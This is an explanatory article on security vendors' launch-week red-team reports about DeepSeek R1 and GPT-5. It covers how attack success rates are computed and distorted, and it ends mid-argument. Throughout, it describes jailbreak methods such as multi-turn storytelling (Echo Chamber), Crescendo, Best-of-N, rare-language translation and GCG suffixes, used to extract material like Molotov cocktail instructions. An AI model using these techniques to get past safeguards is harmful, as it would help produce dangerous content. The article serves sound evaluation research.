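# Security vendors' red-team reports on newly launched AI models

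## What these reports are and when they appear

When a company releases a prominent AI model, firms that sell AI security products often test it and publish their findings while the release is still in the news. Their reports usually give a percentage, or one vivid example, to show how easily the testers got the model to produce material its developer meant it to refuse, such as weapon instructions or malicious code. Most are short blog posts or press releases.

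The best-known reports cover R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and GPT-5, which OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released that August. Vendors attacked both models and reported serious weaknesses in both. The strength of those findings as evidence depends on details that are rarely in the headlines, such as which version of the model the testers attacked and which of its protections were switched on.

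### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A large language model generates text in reply to text. It learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty about explosives and fraud, and nothing in this training stops it from giving that information to users. Developers therefore add safeguards in several places.

One set of safeguards is trained into the model. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples of harmful requests paired with the responses it wants, which for years were mostly refusals. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced refusal training with a new method called "safe completions", according to Tenable, one of the vendors that attacked the model. The aim, according to SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), is a useful response within safety limits instead of an outright refusal. A partial answer on a dangerous subject may therefore be what OpenAI intended, which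 makes it harder to tell whether an attack on GPT-5 has worked.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or business customer places before the user's messages, and the user normally doesn't see it. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* describes it as the text that defines a model's behaviour, limitations and responses. ChatGPT runs GPT-5 with OpenAI's instructions already in place, while a company that connects its own software to the model can write its own instructions or leave them out. SPLX therefore tested GPT-5 with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with one that its own product had strengthened. Results from one of these setups are a poor guide to the others, even though all three are called "GPT-5".

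A guardrail is a separate filter or other control that checks what goes into a model or what comes out. The developer or the customer may run one, and the customer can buy it from a third party. *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (Bachwani, 2025) describes guardrails as real-time filters that detect and block jailbreak attempts. Besides the licence fee, every check takes computing power and can slow the reply, a trade-off that engineers at the security firm CyberArk acknowledge in Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5*.

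Vendors use the word "guardrails" loosely. In Cisco's report on R1, Singer, Karbasi and colleagues wrote that the model "lacks robust guardrails", meaning the protections that came with it, and a few lines later recommended "third-party guardrails", meaning products. A model that refuses too little may well need a third-party filter, but testing the model doesn't show whether the filter works.

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should have stopped. The attacker usually needs only an ordinary user's access. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without rules. Others disguise the forbidden words or approach the subject gradually over several exchanges. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers jailbreak GPT-5 with multi-turn Echo Chamber storytelling* (2025) describes the gradual approach.

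Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The term comes from military exercises. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals* describes AI red teaming as stress-testing a model with prompts designed to expose vulnerabilities. Developers do this to their own models before release, and security vendors do it from outside after release. Much of the vendors' work is automated, with programs that send the attacks, collect the answers, and often sort the successes from the failures. This can be very cheap. Singer and colleagues put the total cost of Cisco's R1 assessment at less than $50.

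### One name, several models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 together with six smaller distilled models, as DeepSeek (2025) announced the same day. The release of several models rather than one matters for reading the vendors' reports.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the answers of a large "teacher" model, so that the student keeps much of the teacher's ability. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while its distilled versions have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* explains that these versions are smaller, pre-existing models that DeepSeek trained further on R1's responses, and that people commonly call them "R1 models" too. DeepSeek started from Meta's Llama and from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Each distilled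 model therefore has its own safety history, partly the work of another company, and there is no particular reason to expect it to refuse the same things as R1.

Several vendors tested distilled models. Qualys attacked the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, which is less than an eightieth the size of R1. Bachwani names that version in the text of the post but only "DeepSeek" in the title. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used one of the largest distilled models and wrote that it had "no reason to believe" the web-hosted versions would respond differently. That is an assumption, which Unit 42 could have checked by testing the hosted version.

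It is less clear which model AppSOC tested. A caption in AppSOC's *Testing the DeepSeek-R1 Model* attributes the risk scores to the "DeepSeek-R1 model". The company has since become PointGuard AI, and the caption in the same post under the new name specifies the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen version, the smallest of the six.

GPT-5 has a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI built it with a router that sends each conversation to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, attacked a version labeled gpt-5-chat, which is only one of the things a customer might mean by "GPT-5".

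### Who publishes them

Seven firms wrote the main reports on the two launches. Three are large, established companies that recently added AI security to their business.

Cisco bought the AI security firm Robust Intelligence in 2024, and researchers from that firm wrote the R1 report with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming*, Narcisi (2026) describes Cisco's product, AI Defense, as a tool that protects businesses against data leakage and the misuse of AI tools. Cisco introduced it in 2025, so it had been on the market for a month at most when the R1 report came out.

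Qualys, whose older business is finding weaknesses in corporate computer systems, was also promoting a new product when it tested DeepSeek's model with TotalAI, which Bachwani calls "newly launched". TotalAI finds the AI systems a customer is running and tests them for jailbreaks and other faults. Tenable, which competes with Qualys in the older business, sells Tenable AI Exposure, which lets a company oversee the AI tools its employees use or build.

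The other four firms are smaller and more specialised:

- Enkrypt AI, which dates from 2022, sells a security and compliance platform that detects and removes threats to a customer's AI applications. Its testing product, Sentry Red Teaming, features in Enkrypt AI's *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025).
- AppSOC, now PointGuard AI, sells a platform that makes an inventory of a company's AI models and data, tests the models, watches for misconfigurations and gives each model a risk score out of ten.
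- SPLX, formerly SplxAI, sells automated red teaming, "prompt hardening" (rewriting a system prompt so that it resists known attacks) and guardrails that block unsafe output while an application is running.
- NeuralTrust is a startup that had introduced a jailbreak technique of its own, Echo Chamber, in June 2025. Jordà closes the firm's GPT-5 post by recommending red teaming and an "AI gateway", a checkpoint between users and a model, and the page invites readers to book a demonstration.

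Most of these companies sell both the kind of test they report on and a remedy for the problems it finds. SPLX included its own remedy in one of the three configurations of GPT-5 it tested.

### The two episodes

| Date | Event | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and six distilled models | 0 |
| 27 January 2025 | US technology shares fall sharply | 7 |
| 31 January 2025 | Cisco, Enkrypt AI and Qualys publish | 11 |
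| 11 February 2025 | AppSOC publishes | 22 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 0 |
| 8 August 2025 | NeuralTrust and SPLX publish; Tenable has jailbroken the model by about this time | 1 |

The common claim that vendors break a new model "within a day" is true of GPT-5 but not of R1, which had been available for eleven days before the first three reports in the table appeared.

The timing of the R1 reports matches the news much more closely. On 27 January, the *Guardian* reported that US stocks had lost $1 trillion in value as investors feared that a Chinese company could match American models at a fraction of the cost. Enkrypt AI (2025) cited that story in the first sentence of its press release four days later. Cisco's post, dated Friday 31 January, also opened with the news, saying that R1 had dominated the headlines "over the last week". By Sunday evening Dyos (2025) had covered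 the post for *Fortune* in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. AppSOC's report came later, on Tuesday 11 February according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Security Testers Uncover ‘Pandora’s Box’ of Cyberthreats*, and still attracted attention. The vendors may not have noticed R1 before everyone else did, so the dates alone are weak evidence of a commercial motive.

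OpenAI presented GPT-5 in an hour-long livestream and, according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?*, released it to the public on 7 August. NeuralTrust and SPLX both published reports the next day. Tenable says it jailbroke the model within 24 hours of release, but its post probably went up somewhat later, because it mentions problems that other people had documented "in recent days".

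NeuralTrust and SPLX were fast partly because both had a routine for testing new models by August 2025. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* notes that NeuralTrust had jailbroken Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, two days after its release, and Jordà says that the GPT-5 post follows the structure of the Grok-4 one. SPLX had already tested Grok 4 and two Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

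Sending the attacks takes less time than reviewing the answers. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 in each of three configurations, over 3,000 in all, and published its results a day after the launch. Unless the firm had early access, which it does not mention, its staff are unlikely to have read most of the answers carefully.

It is harder to establish whether vendors continued this practice in 2026. Cisco was certainly still testing models. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported on 27 July that its researchers had attacked several major chatbots, but the tests had no obvious link to a launch. On 9 November, Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, announced a stronger attacking model for the company's product. The clearest dated tests of individual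 new models that year came from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation rather than a security vendor. *Security Stress Test* (2026) covered DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 11 May, and Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, covered a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 9 November.

### Three kinds of evidence

The vendors' reports use three kinds of evidence. A single demonstration is a documented conversation in which the model produced harmful material for one chosen goal. NeuralTrust and Tenable both did this with GPT-5. A public benchmark is a fixed list of test requests that anyone can download, so other researchers can at least attempt the same test. Cisco tested R1 with 50 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. An in-house test suite is a vendor's own collection of attacks and questions, which outsiders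 usually cannot inspect in full. Enkrypt AI, Qualys, AppSOC and SPLX all used their own suites. Benchmarks and in-house suites both let a vendor calculate an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals, or in some reports of individual attempts, that the testers count as successes.

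## How an attack success rate is calculated

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the model and on at least six choices the tester makes: the list of harmful goals, the attack, the model's configuration, the number of attempts allowed, the judge, and the rule for combining the judge's verdicts. Two competent teams that choose differently can test the same model on the same day and get rates that differ by tens of percentage points.

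### From a list of goals to a percentage

A goal is one thing the attacker wants from the model, such as a convincing phishing email. The tester writes or borrows a list of goals, and the list limits what the test can find. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the risk area named in red-teamers' instructions affects the harms they bring out about as much as the choice of target model does. A model with a low attack success rate on a list mostly about hate speech may still readily write malware.

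The tester then picks an attack. The mildest is to send each goal in plain words. The tester can also wrap the goal in a jailbreak or work towards it over a whole conversation. The choice of attack can change the success rate a lot. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports a rate for Gemini 3 Pro of 18.10% with single messages and 73.35% with conversations.

The model's configuration includes its system prompt, any guardrails, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, the model gives much the same answer every time it gets the same request. At higher temperatures the answers vary, so a request that the model refused once may succeed later. The attempt budget therefore matters. Some testers send each attack once, while others allow hundreds of tries at a goal.

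A judge decides whether each response counts as a success. Human judges are slow and expensive, so large tests mostly use software. The crudest kind searches the response for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. Other judges are models trained to recognise harmful text, or general-purpose models given written scoring instructions.

The last step is arithmetic. Under a common rule, a goal counts as reached if at least one response to it passes the judge. With n goals and up to K tries at each:

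ASR = (number of goals with at least one success in K tries) ÷ n

This rate is a fraction of goals, not of responses, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Some testers instead divide successful attempts by all attempts. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report*, which documents a commercial testing tool, defines the rate as a share of attacks and excludes any attack that gets no valid response.

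The share of goals reached and the share of attempts that succeeded can be very different. Suppose a tester tries 50 goals ten times each, and every goal succeeds exactly once. The share of goals reached is 100%, but the share of attempts that succeeded is 50 out of 500, or 10%. Both figures are correct, and a vendor could report either in a press release as the attack success rate. The share of goals is more relevant when the concern is a patient attacker who will keep trying after refusals, while a business worried about users who try once and give up would learn more from the share of attempts.

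### What extra tries do to the rate

If each try at a goal has probability p of succeeding, and the tries are independent of one another, the probability of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a single try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.05, an attacker who tries once succeeds 5% of the time. Fifty tries all fail with probability 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so an attacker who tries fifty times against the same model succeeds about 92% of the time.

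| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Real tests don't fit this formula exactly. An attack that adapts after each refusal should succeed more often than the formula predicts. Goals also differ in difficulty, which can change the result a lot. Suppose that half the goals on a list have a 10% chance per try and the other half have no chance at all. The average is still 5%, but fifty tries per goal would reach only about half the goals, instead of the 92% they would reach if every goal had a 5% chance. A reader can't work out the share of goals a persistent attacker would reach from the average success rate per attempt, so the tester has to measure and report that share.

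Testers can reasonably allow many attempts, since real attackers can try again too. But a success rate is very hard to interpret without the attempt limit, and unequal limits can decide which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that keeps rewording the request with one that uses a fictional scenario. On Vicuna, an open model, the rewording attack got up to 25 responses per goal and the fictional attack got one. The rewording attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than the fictional attack's. When the researchers allowed both attacks five responses, the rewording attack's rate was 50 points lower than the fictional attack's. They had also cut the rewording attack's parallel searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

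One way around this problem is to report how much a successful attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. A cost is easier to interpret than a success rate with an unstated budget, although it still depends on how good the testers are at finding attacks.

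### When two rates can be compared

A launch-week report often compares the new model with another, and much of the news value is in the gap between their attack success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, examines when such a gap is meaningful. The paper draws on statistics and on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy.

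They use an analogy from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard one are alive after three. These percentages don't show that the new treatment is better, because they measure survival over different periods. Enrolling more patients would make each percentage more precise, but it wouldn't make the comparison valid.

An attack success rate is an estimate. The tester uses results on particular goals to infer an underlying probability of success. The tester has to define that probability by specifying what counts as success, what population of goals the tested ones represent, and what the attacker knows and can do. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The underlying probabilities must be meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must accurately measure its own probability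 (measurement validity). The researchers argue that published comparisons often fail to meet one or both conditions.

Their main example of a failure of coherence is a study by Huang and colleagues, who attacked Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang's team reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established attack called GCG. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings. The researchers drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. GCG adds a string of characters to the request. The researchers ran GCG for 500 steps to improve the string, but then took just one response.

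The comparison is therefore between the best of 392 tries and a single try. As the table above shows, a 1% chance of success per try becomes 98% over 392 tries, so Generation Exploitation could have won by a huge margin without being the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have judged 392 of the strings that GCG produced during its search.

They also repeated the experiment, drawing 49 responses for every goal at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature. The uneven difficulty described earlier explains the difference. At higher temperatures, many goals became harder to reach, but fewer had almost no chance of success, and even a small chance per response becomes much larger over 49 tries.

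Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 tries per goal, against a baseline in which they sent the plain request once. In another re-run, Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain request 50 tries as well. On Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the safest models in the original study, the repeated plain request achieved 83% of the 160 goals. That was nearly as many as the best of the 17 jailbreaks, which had achieved 88%, and more than many of the others, which had achieved less than 60%.

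The 0.83 needs careful interpretation because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original study and a temperature of 2.0, which is high enough to make a model's text erratic. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is a useful check because it used a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running open models. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. A judge that looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while a stricter judge, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 25. Repeating requests clearly works, but how well it works depends a great deal on the judge used.

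A vendor avoids the mistake in the 392-to-one comparison by testing the new model and the comparator with the same goals, attacks and budget. Readers make that mistake when they compare percentages from different vendors, which have probably used different goals and budgets. Even when one vendor tests both models identically, the comparison can be unfair, because the judge may make more mistakes on one model than on the other.

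### When the judge is wrong

For a test with one response per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a fallible judge will report on average:

expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Here α (alpha) is the true probability that an attack succeeds, under the tester's intended definition of success. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes. A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the formula reduces to α.

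In the paper's worked example, two models are equally safe. Attacks succeed half the time against each (α = 0.5), and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. Yet the expected measured success rate is 0.60 for one model and 0.46 for the other. To get 0.60, the judge must catch 90% of successful attacks and wrongly count 30% of failed ones as successes, since 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. To get 0.46, it must catch 76% and wrongly count 16%. A 14-point gap between a new model and its comparator could therefore come entirely from the judge's errors, even if the judge is reported to be "80% accurate" on both models.

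A judge's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models.

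A poor judge can badly distort the attack success rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several automated judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 responses. A rule-based judge had a false positive rate of 23%, and a judge built on the older language model BERT missed 74% of the jailbreaks. If those error rates held elsewhere, the formula would give a score of 23% to a model that was never jailbroken when the rule-based judge was used, and 26% to a model that was jailbroken every time when the BERT judge was used.

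Nguyen and colleagues found an even wider spread between judges for an attack that translates requests into languages that are rare in a model's training data. Across three models, its success rate was 96.0% with the judge that looked for refusal phrases and 2.7% with the stricter one. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but wouldn't help a criminal.

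Readers can't correct for the choice of judge by assuming that some judges are consistently stricter than others, because one judge can be stricter on one attack and more lenient on another. In the same study, a trained classifier put the success rate at 62.7% for the translation attack and zero for the fictional-scenario attack, while the judge that had scored translation much lower put the fictional scenario at 37.3%.

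*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against human labels on 6,642 responses, far more than the 100-response comparison. On a balanced sample of these, four established judges, including the classifier that comes with HarmBench, did only slightly better than chance. The result is less damning than it sounds, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easily classified plain refusals. Still, the flagged responses are the ones that count towards a published success rate.

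The study corrects for this by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. If a judge flags a response for 60% of goals and half of those flags are wrong, the corrected rate is 30%. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack called Best-of-N from first place to last. Best-of-N sends many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that looks most harmful, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

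False positives accumulate over repeated tries, as real successes do. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that on the 20 hardest prompts in its tests, nearly all the apparent jailbreaks were the judge's mistakes, which affected about 1.4% of responses. That would hardly matter with one try per goal, but with fifty independent tries, the judge would record at least one success on roughly half of such goals (1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.51), even if the model never complied.

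### Harmless questions on a "harmful" list

A bad list of goals can distort the attack success rate even when the budget and the judge are perfect. If the list includes harmless questions and the judge counts every answer as a success, normal behavior is recorded as failure. Suppose 20% of the questions are harmless and the model answers all of them, while attacks succeed on 10% of the rest. The reported rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 28%, nearly three times the rate on the harmful questions.

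Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak, depending on the model. In a few categories the figure was 80% or more. One "harmful" request in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that a full answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities and clearly wouldn't for two. The other seven were borderline, often because they asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

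Harmless questions also distort comparisons between models. A model that refuses to discuss dating apps scores better than one that answers, although refusing only makes it less useful. Comparisons between topics can mislead too, because nobody has calibrated the questions for difficulty. A model may look worse on adult content than on hate speech merely because the adult content questions were milder.

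Sending the plain requests first, without any attack, is a simple safeguard. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, does this with 1,200 prompts before it tests jailbreaks on text models, on the grounds that a jailbreak test needs requests that models normally refuse. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the resulting measure:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

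A model that gives 90% safe responses normally and 70% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. If the judge marks a harmless question as a failure both times, the error doesn't change the gap. The benchmark requires the same judge in both rounds, but a judge that makes more mistakes on jailbroken text would still distort the gap.

### What a tester should disclose

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for comparing attack success rates. Testers should define what they are measuring, including what counts as a success and what the attacker can do. They should compare only quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and check that a full answer to each "harmful" request would really be harmful. Where the judge's error rates could differ between models or attacks, testers should report them separately and correct for the differences. Nguyen and colleagues add that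 competing attacks should have equal response budgets, and that testers should report how failures accumulate as someone keeps asking.

*Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes a methods statement for any score that an AI judge produces. The statement would include the judge's exact version and settings, how the tester handled refusals and unreadable verdicts, and the share of verdicts that change when the same judge grades the same items twice. If the tester used only one judge, the statement would also include the share that change when a judge from another developer grades the items. When the judge in the paper's tests was free to depart from its scoring guide, grading twice with the same judge changed nearly as many verdicts as switching judges did.

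Official documents are less directly useful than these researchers' proposals, because most of them cover related kinds of test. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, and asked for comments by 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. According to Executive Gov, a news site about the US government, the draft says testers should give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. This would improve the reporting of small tests. With 50 goals and a measured rate of 50%, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%, before any allowance for the judge's mistakes. A companion report, introduced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical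 Models*, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance, which is very similar to confusing goals with attempts.

NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, builds on the NIST draft in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide recommends that evaluators check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare. Both practices would suit a launch-week report very well, although the guide does not cover red teaming and explicitly excludes tests of safeguards.

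MLCommons comes closest to listing what a red-team tester should record. Goel and colleagues ask for the random seeds, the judge's configuration, the scoring rules, and a log of every prompt and response that includes the time, model version and attack configuration. An outsider with those records could recalculate the rate using a different scoring rule or judge, but the records are meant for auditors and need not be public. MLCommons still describes this version of the benchmark, v0.5, as a draft release.

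OWASP, a nonprofit organisation that publishes widely used guidance on software security, announced a guide to red teaming generative AI on 22 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek released R1. The announcement (OWASP, 2025) presents the guide as a method for assessing risk. OWASP later published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* to help organisations choosing a testing firm distinguish serious testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the criteria: a good vendor provides reproducible results, uses transparent metrics and has people verify its most serious findings, and buyers should be wary of severity scores that the vendor does not explain. The criteria are advice to customers, so a vendor that publishes only a percentage breaks no rule, and customers have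 to ask how many attempts it made and who judged the results.

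## Single demonstrations: one successful jailbreak of GPT-5

Two of the three main reports on GPT-5, from NeuralTrust and Tenable, give no attack success rate. Each presents a single conversation in which the model explained how to make a Molotov cocktail. NeuralTrust published first, on 8 August 2025.

Martí Jordà, who ran the test and wrote it up, was fairly careful in describing what it had found. Jordà tried a single objective by hand, described the results as "qualitative" and recorded one "successful instance". The attack hid the request in a story that the model continued over several prompts, none of which openly asked for anything harmful. Jordà didn't report how many conversations had failed, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

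NeuralTrust updated the page in October 2026, and the new version is easier to misread. It lists hate speech as another target category, although the only result from the firm's own test of GPT-5 is still the Molotov cocktail. A table headed "GPT-5 Security Profile" includes a success rate of more than 90% for Echo Chamber, the firm's jailbreak technique. That rate comes from tests on older models, and NeuralTrust published it in June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5.

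### Which GPT-5

Jordà attacked gpt-5-chat, one of several models with "GPT-5" in the name that OpenAI offers through its API, which lets developers' software send requests to the models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), plain "gpt-5" is the reasoning model, while the chat version is a separate, non-reasoning model used in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch, calls the fast model gpt-5-main and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI doesn't state outright that gpt-5-chat and gpt-5-main are the same model, but the descriptions match, and the developer Nils Durner tentatively concluded that they are.

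OpenAI tested gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking by combining known jailbreaks with harmful requests and having another model judge the answers. On violent topics, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 5.2% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.1%. A jailbreak of gpt-5-chat is therefore weak evidence about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model.

One reason to test the fast model, as NeuralTrust did, is that it answers most questions in ChatGPT but seems to have had less outside scrutiny than gpt-5-thinking. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5 for OpenAI, but OpenAI describes that work in the system card as an assessment of gpt-5-thinking.

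Repeating the test exactly would be difficult even with the right name, because OpenAI could change the model behind it. Another tester would also need to know the date of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* describes the name as pointing to the version "previously used in ChatGPT", and Durner quotes an earlier wording, "currently used". NeuralTrust's updated page no longer includes the name gpt-5-chat. It also gives GPT-5's context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) as 400,000 tokens, or word fragments. That is the reasoning model's limit, and the chat version's is 128,000.

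### Tenable's test and the earlier one on Grok-4

Tenable published its demonstration on 11 August. Its researchers used Crescendo, a technique that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, in which the attacker begins with harmless questions and gradually asks for more. The successful conversation took "just four questions", but Tenable didn't report how many attempts the researchers made or which GPT-5 variant they tested. If they used ChatGPT, OpenAI's router could have sent their questions to either model.

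NeuralTrust had published more numbers a month earlier, when it attacked Grok-4. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) reports success rates of 67% when the goal was a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. The firm's researchers ran these tests by hand over two days, combining Echo Chamber with Crescendo.

Pignati doesn't report how many attempts each rate is based on. The three rates are consistent with 30 attempts at each goal, but also with two successes in three attempts, one in two and three in ten. If the first rate came from 20 successes in 30 attempts, its exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 83%. If it came from two successes in three, the interval would run from about 9% to 99%.

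It is also unclear which failures NeuralTrust counted. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack*, the first prompts were too direct and set off Grok-4's safeguards, so the team made them subtler. Leaving out that early failure would raise the success rate, possibly by a lot with only a few attempts.

### From the post to the headlines

Techzine's headline, *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours*, is true, but it omits which GPT-5 variant was tested and that NeuralTrust tested only one objective. A subheading in the article, "GPT-5 clearly less robust", refers to a comparison with the older GPT-4o. Jordà tested no other model for the post. SPLX made the comparison in a separate test, and Techzine took it from another news site's account.

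Other outlets added different claims. SecurityWeek kept the name gpt-5-chat but said in its headline that red teams jailbroke GPT-5 "With Ease", which is hard to judge without knowing how many attempts failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak* called the test a "study" and reported that themes of urgency and survival made the model more likely to cooperate. NeuralTrust would have had to compare success rates with and without those themes to establish that, and it published no such rates.

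The clearest mistake is in Cyber Security News' *GPT-5 Jailbroken With Echo Chamber and Storytelling Attacks*, which attributed the jailbreak's success to GPT-5's "enhanced reasoning capabilities", although NeuralTrust had attacked the non-reasoning model.

### One exploit as proof

Security researchers have a good reason to publish single successes. A claim that a system is secure covers every possible attack, so one working exploit disproves it, with no need for a sample or a control group. Chouldechova and colleagues object to many comparisons of attack success rates but exempt this use of red teaming. They describe it as a type of "existence proof" that yields valuable examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for.

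Both GPT-5 reports hold up reasonably well on those terms. NeuralTrust showed that spreading a harmful request over a conversation could get past gpt-5-chat's safeguards. Tenable got the same kind of content by a different method at about the same time, so the first success was probably not a fluke. Examples like these can also help a developer. NeuralTrust says on its updated page that it told OpenAI about its results before publishing them, and Tenable noted that OpenAI was working on fixes.

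The comparison with ordinary software is limited, however, because an attack that worked once on a language model may fail nine times out of ten, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. An exploit for a software bug will often work every time on the same version, and an engineer can find and correct the faulty code.

OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-5 was impossible to jailbreak. Its system card gave the 5.2% figure for the fast model and the conclusions of a Microsoft team that had spent several weeks attacking gpt-5-thinking. That team found the reasoning model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks, but said that tailored attacks over several messages "may occasionally succeed", though they take a lot of effort and the harm is generally moderate. NeuralTrust and Tenable found a specific example of a weakness that OpenAI had already disclosed in general terms.

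### Why one more success says little

A customer choosing a model already knows that jailbreaks exist and wants to know whether this model is worse than the alternatives. A single successful jailbreak helps answer that question only if it is much more likely with weak safeguards than with strong ones.

Suppose a reader thinks a new model is equally likely to have weak or strong safeguards. Suppose also that skilled testers with a day to spare can jailbreak 99% of weak models and 95% of strong ones. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a successful jailbreak if the model is weak, divided by the probability if it is strong:

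0.99 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.04

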